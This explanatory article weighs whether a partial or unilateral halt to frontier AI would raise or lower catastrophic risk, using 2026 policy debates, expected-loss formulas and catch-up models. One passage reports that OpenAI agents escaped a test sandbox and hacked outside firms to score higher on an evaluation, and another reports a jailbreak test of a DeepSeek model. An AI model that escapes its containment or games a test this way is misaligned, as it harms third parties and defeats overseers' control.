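# Would a unilateral or partial halt to frontier AI raise or lower catastrophic risk? The argument and the nuclear-weapons comparison

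## What a partial halt means and who wants one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A halt, or pause, stops the work that makes those models more capable, though safety research and the use of existing models may continue. A halt is partial when it binds some frontier developers but not all, such as a group of companies or allied countries. A unilateral halt is the smallest kind of partial halt, in which one company or country stops while its rivals remain free to continue.

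People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether such a halt would help. Some hold that a developer who thinks its product might cause a catastrophe should stop building it, whatever anyone else does. Others reply that the work would continue elsewhere, and that a careful developer who stops lets a careless one take the lead. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of very large, hard-to-reverse harm from loss of control of AI, from its misuse, or from war and domination by whoever holds it.

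### How developers build frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the values to make the network better at predicting what comes next. In later stages, they give it tasks, such as writing working code, and reinforce whatever succeeds. All of this takes computing power, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips housed in data centres. In a policy paper on AI in 2028, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls computing power the most important ingredient of a frontier model. Chips and data centres come up constantly in arguments about slowing down AI, partly because computing power is so important and partly because governments can see and count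 them.

The other main ingredient is research, and AI now does a good deal of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80 percent of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. AI building better AI is called recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, divides it into three stages. In the first, humans design the experiments and AI helps. In the second, AI does most of the work under human supervision. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its own successor without human involvement. Parekh places the industry in the second stage.

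People fear losing control of AI because developers reinforce a model's behaviour rather than write its aims directly, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour outside it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts an example that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. To score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The economic damage was minimal, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast assumes more capable agents with the same faults,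 and the July incident is evidence only of the faults. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent.

A malicious person can misuse a capable model even if the model itself isn't rebellious. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites an Anthropic report on users in unnamed countries who tried to get Claude to help with research that could be used to build biological weapons.

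Another fear is domination by the winner. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* collects Amodei's warnings about this, including a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to watch everything anyone does, and his particular worry that the Chinese Communist Party might develop more advanced AI than the United States. Many of the people involved, including Amodei, fear both domination and losing control of AI. Much of the dispute over halts comes from holding these fears together, because the first is a reason to stay ahead and the second is a reason to slow down.

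### What the word "pause" covers

At least six proposals go by the name of a pause, and they differ in who stops and in what everyone else does meanwhile.

| Proposal | Who stops | What the others do |
|---|---|---|
| Halt by one company | A single developer | Carry on if they wish |
| Halt by several companies | The developers that agree to it | Outsiders carry on if they wish |
| Halt by one country | Every developer under one government | Other countries carry on if they wish |
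| Conditional halt | One party, which gives notice that it will resume if others do not follow | Follow, or see the halt end |
| Global halt | Every frontier developer | Nobody remains outside |
| Pacing | Nobody; capability work slows so that safety work can keep up | Depends on who joins |

The leader is the developer or country that is ahead, and the follower is the nearest one behind it. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still before the follower drew level. Some of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas, published work, model outputs or stolen secrets. If the leader halts and produces no new ideas, the follower has no new ones to take from it. Meanwhile, unused computing power and ideas may build up into an overhang, which allows a sudden jump when the halt ends. If the halt rests on an agreement, a party may resume the forbidden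 work, secretly or openly, which is called a breakout. Verification is how each party checks that the others are complying.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants individual companies to stop unconditionally. This position is known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström argues on moral grounds that whoever is on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. An older scheme, from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, involves several companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and tells the others, who pause related work too. They resume once they have adequate precautions in place. Developers outside the scheme have none of these duties, so the halt is partial unless every developer joins.

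Supporters of a global halt include the more than 50,000 people who, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in 2025. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. ControlAI, a campaign group, holds a similar position. Amadori, who works there, argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment.

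The conditional halt, in which a developer stops first and threatens to resume, is easy to confuse with a promise to stop once rivals make the same promise. The AI researcher David Krueger, keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, uses the phrase "conditional pause" for a sequence in which company leaders agree to one, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. He adds that the United States would not pause alone at any step. He seems to mean an exchange of promises. Nobody would lose any lead by making such a promise, but it would provide no extra time until the others accepted because developers would keep working.

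### Mutual proposals and one-sided rebuttals

Opponents of a pause often argue against a version its supporters haven't proposed. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China that each side could verify, and an opponent keeps answering that America must not pause alone. Alexander quotes Krueger and two others to show what campaigners ask for. PauseAI, the largest activist group in the area, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the aim is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop, so that no country falls behind by agreeing.

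The satire is weak evidence of what opponents believe, since its author is sympathetic to a pause, but statements by American officials fit the pattern. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on September 8, 2026, that a pause is impossible for America "because the Chinese won't pause". *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium five days later because "China will overlap us". Both remarks are objections to a halt by one country. They would have little force against a treaty that bound China. Opponents of such a treaty would have to argue instead that China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat.

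Some people do hold the view that the opponents attack, though. Alexander's dialogue includes a challenge to name anyone who demands a unilateral pause. Häggström demands one for companies, and Alexander wrote a separate essay, *Against SURA*, to argue with people of that view. The public statements can also be misread. The superintelligence statement names no country and sets no condition about rivals, so a legislator could take it as a request to ban the work at home immediately.

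Campaigners are pressing individual countries to act now, though mostly for measures short of a halt. Krueger focuses on the United States, arguing that China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, and that Pennsylvania's governor has ordered developers who seek state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment. Communities support these measures because of electricity bills, water use and noise, and rarely because of catastrophic risk. But if the restrictions reduce the computing power available to American developers, they slow only American development, whatever the motive, because Chinese data centres don't have to comply.

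### The slowdown debate of 2026

Calls for a pause predate the current alarm. An open letter in March 2023 proposed a six-month pause. TIME reported that Elon Musk signed it but the most powerful people at the AI companies did not, and that many critics thought the idea implausible. Amodei now says a pause then would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

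The companies themselves took up the subject in 2026. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a mechanism to let leading developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Quartz (2026) reported. Not everyone took the call at face value. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days earlier, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports the suspicion that such warnings focus regulators on frontier AI while the company keeps racing to develop it.

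The Hugging Face attack came to light in July, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work in response. A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures soon after publication and later 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

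The signatories' rank matters more than their number. Mowshowitz quotes a tally of 546 signatories among 5,567 employees at Anthropic, 350 among 10,473 at OpenAI and 199 among 10,219 at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 4 percent overall. But Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording too soft because readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either today's security problems or the end of humanity.

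September brought the argument to the front pages. On the 8th, the day of Bessent's remark, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", in posts reproduced by Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Four days later came Amodei's essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for a change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development drastically since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident could have happened, in some form, at any frontier company. The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

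1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that someone can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

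Amodei states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Slower progress is meant to give researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His essay also asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing dismissed the plan, and this request helps to explain why.

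Within a day, the heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed. Martin sees the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. On that reading, the endorsements carried little risk because they committed nobody to slowing first.

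The government declined to organise the slowdown. President Trump said on September 13 that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The same day, Speaker Johnson told Congress to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer, while they were waiting for the government to act. Treasury Secretary Bessent became more open to talks with China, but not to slowing development. In October he criticised "alarmism" but allowed that more cooperation with China was desirable, International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported. By November the two governments were in dialogue about testing models and communicating about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow development,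 according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation instead. The proposed law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. It would also impose a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly stronger model to improve the next one.

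Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if safety work fell short, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The same month, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. These steps amount to pacing by one company, and they include a short, limited halt. The gap between 14 days and 60 roughly indicates how much Anthropic thinks it can slow down alone. Häggström calculated that 14-day waits would add 84 days in total if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, an assumption meant to be optimistic.

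A week later, in a post on December 6, Amodei said that the American industry should not pause unilaterally, but that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "yes, we should do it". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes the post and a reply from Beijing in favour of global governance. Amodei rated the chances of such a pause very low but thought it worth trying for anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the word "undesirable" in the November essay, unless it referred only to pauses that exclude China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he considers another outcome more realistic, in which democracies slow down while security and export controls hold China back, and China limits its own development because AI threatens the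 Communist Party's rule.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

People on every side of this debate cite the atomic bomb. Opponents of a one-sided halt recall that the United States began the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, because it feared a German one, and conclude that it was better for the Allies to have the weapon than for Hitler. Signatories of the July letter draw other lessons from this history. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project to warn that fear of falling behind can lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported. Supporters of a treaty cite nuclear inspections as proof that enemies can check on each other. The history supports the case against halting only if Germany was close enough to get the bomb and Allied restraint would have made that more likely. Even then, the comparison applies to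 AI only if the main danger lies in who holds the technology, since a model that escapes its developer's control would be dangerous whoever developed it.

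## The calculation that decides whether a halt lowers risk

A leader that halts gains time to make its AI safe, but its rival gains time to catch up. Both sides of the dispute weigh these effects, usually without numbers. Writing the comparison out separates disagreements about how dangerous the technology is from disagreements about how dangerous the rival is.

### Expected loss with and without a halt

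Suppose either the leader or its nearest rival will be the first to build AI powerful enough to end the contest. Comparing the risk with and without a halt requires four quantities, shown here with illustrative values that nobody has measured.

| Symbol | Meaning | Without a halt | With a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the rival finishes first | 0.10 | Unknown |
| r | Chance of catastrophe if the leader finishes first | 0.20 | 0.12 |
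| s | Chance of catastrophe if the rival finishes first | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| d | Harm of a rival's victory without a catastrophe | A matter of judgement | The same |

An expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a safe victory for the leader as 0. The harm of a rival's safe victory, d, normally lies between the two. Someone who sets d at 0.3 thinks such a victory would be as bad as a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Because d already includes domination by the rival, r and s cover only the other catastrophes, chiefly loss of control.

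The leader finishes first with probability 1 − q, and the expected loss in that case is r. The rival finishes first with probability q. Its victory leads to catastrophe with probability s, and otherwise to a safe victory with harm d. Altogether:

Expected loss = (1 − q) × r + q × [s + (1 − s) × d]

A halt helps if it lowers the expected loss. Here q0 and r0 are the values without a halt, and q1 and r1 are the values with one. If d is 0.3, the expected loss from a rival's victory is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.3, or 0.51. Without a halt, the total expected loss is 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.51, or 0.231. With a halt, it is (1 − q1) × 0.12 + q1 × 0.51, which simplifies to 0.12 + 0.39 × q1. That is below 0.231 as long as q1 is below about 28 percent, so this halt would help even if it nearly tripled the rival's chance of winning.

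The limit moves a long way when d changes and everything else stays the same:

| d | Cost of a rival's victory | Expected loss without a halt | The halt helps if q1 is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.231 | about 28% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.280 | about 18% |

The bottom row is the Hitler case, in which the rival's victory is as bad as the catastrophe. Physicists on the American bomb project faced a choice of this kind. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists were still somewhat worried about it when they tested the bomb in 1945. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) attributes the decision to go ahead partly to fear of a German bomb.

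The condition for a halt to help can also be written like this:

(q1 − q0) × (cost of a rival's victory − r1) < (1 − q0) × (r0 − r1)

The left side is the extra chance that the rival wins, multiplied by how much worse that would be than a win by the leader after a halt. The right side is the safety gained, multiplied by the chance that the leader would have won without the halt. In the example, d affects only the left side, so the right side stays at 0.072.

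Two people could accept every technical number in the example, agree that a halt would raise the rival's chance of winning to 25 percent, and still disagree about whether the halt lowers risk. If one sets d at 0.3, the halt cuts the expected loss from 0.231 to about 0.218. If the other sets d at 0.6, the halt raises it from 0.252 to 0.270. The halt lowers the expected loss only when d is below about 0.43. The two disagree only about the rival, but they might argue at length about AI safety without realizing it.

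Published models contain the same kind of judgement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when pausing is in a country's own interest. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses and still wins has no such chance, but pausing makes it less likely to win. The paper's formulas can be converted to the scale used here. If two countries are level and one pauses while the other races, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 percent when the route to superintelligence is fairly uncertain. The pause is then worthwhile only if d is below about 0.32. When the route is more predictable, a small difference in speed matters more, so the racer's chance rises to 82 percent and d has to be below about 0.10.

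A leader well ahead should pause in more cases. If it starts with a 90 percent chance of winning, it should pause in the more uncertain setting even at a d of 1. That result overstates the case for pausing because it assumes a halt removes all of the leader's risk, which a real halt would be unlikely to do.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause agreement between two AI powers. Gan values a country's survival at 1 and its control over the outcome at a further 4, but says no evidence guides either value. A country that survives its rival's victory therefore loses four fifths of what it could have had, which makes d 0.8. At that value, neither of the evenly matched countries in the other model would pause alone.

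### How bad would a rival's victory be?

The value of d is the chance that a rival who finishes first, with its AI under control, then dominates everyone else, multiplied by how bad that would be relative to catastrophe. If the chance is one third and domination is nine tenths as bad as catastrophe, d is 0.3.

Amodei argues in detail in *The Adolescence of Technology* that both parts are large. He pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military owned it and nobody else had an equivalent, he argues, that country would outsmart the others at every turn. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat any army and then follow individual citizens around. AI could read the world's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. At present a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse. A dictator with powerful AI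 wouldn't need them, so a dictatorship might become almost impossible to overthrow. Amodei thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to this outcome.

He also answers the objection that nuclear weapons might deter conquest. AI might locate missile submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover through propaganda and surveillance might never reach a point where a nuclear response seemed justified. Other countries would need comparably powerful AI to build defences, and recursive self-improvement may let a country that gets ahead keep extending its lead.

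In September Amodei applied this to the slowdown debate. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he predicts that Chinese projects will take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, "even if they avoid those risks", will be able to dominate democracies militarily. These two dangers closely match the bracket in the formula, which adds s to d in the cases where those alignment risks are avoided.

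Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the link from a Chinese lead to domination "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries could lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics and factory use. The lead that matters is in a specific capability that the other side can't counter, that can be deployed at scale, and that lasts beyond the next model release. Drones, for example, also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, none of which comes with a better model. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will stay obedient. In the September passage, Amodei avoids this contradiction by treating escape and obedience as separate possibilities.

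The objection about missing steps is stronger. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months militarily meaningless, since armed forces take years to absorb AI. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a government could deploy a new capability in weeks. Its best example is Claude Mythos. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking abilities. Both could be right about different weapons, because a hacking tool works as soon as someone runs it, while a drone army takes factories and time to build. An early Chinese lead in cyberattack would be serious, but it would fall far short of giving China control of the world.

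Much therefore depends on whether a small lead grows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI passing through numbered capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They doubt that anyone could get that far ahead. Large states can steal models, competitors can learn from a leader's outputs, and a country that feared subjugation might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first. But they leave the question open, because AI that improves its own algorithms could advance fast enough to create such a gap. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic supports the first step of Amodei's argument. It is weaker evidence that a lead would keep growing, because followers can use AI in their research too.

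The harm of domination is harder to settle with evidence. A comment under the online forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues for a low figure because a rival who wins is unlikely to wipe out the loser and would carry forward whatever values the two sides share. Extinction would leave nothing to carry forward, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that it may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. But they deal mainly with national self-interest, and d depends on whose loss is counted. An American official may count lost American power as a harm in itself, while someone concerned with humanity as a whole would count only the harm that China would do with that power and the United States would not.

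That second way of counting must also include the harm the leader might do by abusing its victory. Amodei's list of those who might seize power with AI includes democracies competitive in AI, after the Communist Party, and AI companies further down. Doubts about the leader weaken the case against a halt, but modest doubts do so only slightly. If the leader's safe victory carried a harm of 0.1 instead of 0, the limit on q1 in the main example would rise from 28 to about 31 percent.

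My reading of the evidence is that a d close to 1 needs a runaway lead, and nobody has shown that one is likely.

### When it hardly matters who wins

In the formula, d is multiplied by 1 − s, the chance that the rival's victory is safe. If AI is very likely to escape whoever builds it, that chance is small and the rival's politics rarely affect the outcome. Suppose s is 0.85 and a halt lowers the leader's risk from 0.80 to 0.60, with q0 still 0.10. The halt then lowers overall risk as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below 82 percent if d is 0, or below 55 percent if d is 1. Both limits are above 50 percent, so the halt can lower risk even if it makes the rival more likely to win than the leader.

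Both risks could be high for several reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI need not seize power to cause a disaster. Countries might go to war to stop a rival from getting it. Rapid disruptions might accumulate until societies collapse, or people might gradually hand over so much to obedient AI systems that they lose control anyway. These dangers would remain even if the technical problem of making AI follow instructions were solved. Carlsmith (2026) argues more bluntly in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that if humanity would survive only by restraining AI, then opposing restraint amounts to saying "our plan is to die". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also worries that badly designed restraint could cede ground to authoritarian regimes.

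High risk alone doesn't justify a halt, though, because the halt has to reduce that risk. If the extra time lowered the leader's risk only from 0.80 to 0.78, the limits would fall to about 36 percent with d at 0 and 18 percent with d at 1. Someone who thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone, and that another year of research would barely help, has little to gain from a halt that only moves the disaster to another country. Their case for a halt would have to rest on the value of the delay itself, which the formula leaves out.

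People who expect the leader to be safer than its rival also have to justify that expectation. Anthropic reports that as of last year only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. That is a large difference in protection against misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about loss of control, and the incidents that most alarmed Amodei this year happened at American companies, including his own.

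The gap between r and s also matters less than one might expect. In the original example, setting s to 0.20, the leader's risk at full speed, would raise the limit from 28 to about 33 percent with d at 0.3. Changing d from 0.3 to 0 would raise it to 50 percent.

### Two dangerous programmes at once

The formula assumes that one programme wins and that its success or failure settles the outcome. Anthropic itself rejects this assumption, describing AI as a continuing competition with no finish line. In such a competition, both programmes can be dangerous at the same time, and the one behind can cause a catastrophe even after the leader has developed its AI safely.

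In Gan's model, the risk that remains after a 24-month pause by both countries depends heavily on whether one country's success ends the danger from the other. If the first country to reach the final level of capability ends the danger from both, perhaps by stepping in to stop the other, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent. If each country's programme remains dangerous until that country finishes, the chance is 79 percent. The calibration is illustrative. A leader who wins safely has solved the problem only if it can also prevent or survive a disaster abroad. The more aggressively it would have to act to do so, the less its victory resembles the harmless outcome that the formula scores as 0.

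Rules that make the leader safer can also raise the total risk. In Gan's model, when the follower is free to race, a monthly cap on the leader's risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but makes a catastrophe more likely overall. The cap slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up and have highly capable AI of its own.

A halt may also change s. Suppose d stays at 0.3. If the leader shares its safety research and the rival uses it, s might fall from 0.30 to 0.20, which would raise the limit to about 35 percent. If the halt narrows the gap and both sides take less care over safety, s might rise to 0.40, which would lower the limit to about 24 percent. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, which expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, regards a tight race as the most dangerous situation and concludes that every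 month of lead matters for safety.

Hostility itself can have this effect. In *Racing to the precipice*, an early model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), more enmity between teams can increase the danger of disaster because each team has a reason to skimp on precautions to avoid losing. A belief that d is high can therefore raise both r and s. A government that says a rival's victory would end freedom may be right, but saying so also gives its own developers a reason to hurry.

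A halt can also change the rival's speed. It slows the rival by reducing diffusion, and it may persuade the rival's government to slow down or to spend more. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that Americans who expect pacing to let China win misjudge China's capabilities. If that is right, q1 may stay under the limit even for people who set d high.

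## How fast rivals catch up when the leader stops

In the formula, q1 is the rival's chance of finishing first if the leader halts. It depends heavily on catch-up time, because a leader that resumes before its rival catches up is still ahead. A rival six months behind might need a year to catch up, or less than five months, depending on how much of its progress comes from the leader.

### Own research and diffusion

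A follower's progress comes partly from its own research, which would carry on if the leader disappeared, and partly from diffusion, which is whatever it learns or steals from the leader. Gan adds the two together:

Follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap shrinks because the follower has less left to copy.

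Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G0. If a and δ stay constant, the catch-up time T follows in four steps:

1. The leader stands still, so the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, which starts at a + δG0.
2. As the gap shrinks, diffusion weakens and the follower slows down. Its speed decays exponentially at the rate δ, so after t months it is (a + δG0) × e^(−δt).
3. When the follower draws level, it has nothing left to copy, and its speed has fallen to a. Therefore (a + δG0) × e^(−δT) = a.
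4. Dividing both sides by a and taking natural logarithms gives T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG0 / a.

The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. If it was keeping pace with the leader, its speed at the halt would have closed the whole gap in six months, or about 16.7 percent of it per month. The only values that fit both the lag and the catch-up time are a δ of about 13.3 percent and a u of about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80 percent, of the follower's initial progress. The table shows what happens next, in percentages of the original gap.

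| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Closed per month by own research | Closed per month by diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan's full model also includes growth in computing power and the effect of better AI on the speed of research. In that version, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap per month. With those two figures, the simple formula gives about 16 months, compared with 12 in the full model, because it leaves out how the follower's own research speeds up during the halt.

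Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the diffusion share from them, so none of these numbers is a measurement. Citing the 81 percent as evidence that catching up takes a year would be circular. The share is also sensitive to the lag. If catching up still takes 12 months, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag.

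### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down still adds to the gap while the follower narrows it. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap G changes at the rate v − a − δG, where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the rate at which diffusion closes the gap. The gap settles at (v − a) / δ, where that rate is zero. The follower can overtake only if v is less than a, because diffusion alone can't carry it past the leader.

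In the simple example, the follower's own research is about a fifth of its total speed, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its former pace without ever losing the lead. The threshold is lower in Gan's full model, where the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full pace at the same capability. Gan also assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so cutting computing power slows research by a smaller proportion. The leader could therefore cut the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50 percent to about 0.86 percent and stay ahead. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes after about 20 months.

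A leader that slows down can still see its lead shrink, even if it stays ahead. If the leader in the simple example slowed to half its former pace, the gap would settle at about 37 percent of its original size, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just under seven. A country that slows down for long enough could therefore have too little time left for the halt it was keeping in reserve.

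These results depend on the follower being weak on its own. Gan also considers a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it. This follower catches up in 4.4 months, rather than six, because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress. In a milder case, the follower also learns nothing from the leader but does enough research of its own to match the main example's initial speed, and it catches up in 6.0 months. On the day of the halt, an observer would see the same lag and speed in this case as in the 12-month case.

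A follower can overtake a paused leader and still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stops for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader reaches the final level of capability first, less than four months after restarting. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own slow research. A follower with equal computing power would not have this handicap.

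### How far behind Chinese models are

The two bodies with the most systematic estimates put China months behind the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in five fields, and kept two of them private so that developers couldn't train models on the answers.

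Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. The Beijing company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on June 16. The model's overall capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity tasks such as hacking, it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

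The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For 2026, it compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the trained values so that anyone can run them. The best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. This is only a rough guide to China's position, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese but not every Chinese model is open.

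The four-month figure may also understate the gap, because the same difference in capability amounts to fewer months of lag when the leader speeds up. Four months corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, 8 points would take nearly seven months.

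News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that it was 2.7 percent in Stanford University's annual AI Index. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts saw it fall from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. These are differences in test scores, and they can't be converted into time without knowing how hard the tests are. On the three mathematics competitions CAISI used, GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all scored 95 percent or more. A model could be a year behind and still score nearly as well on such a test.

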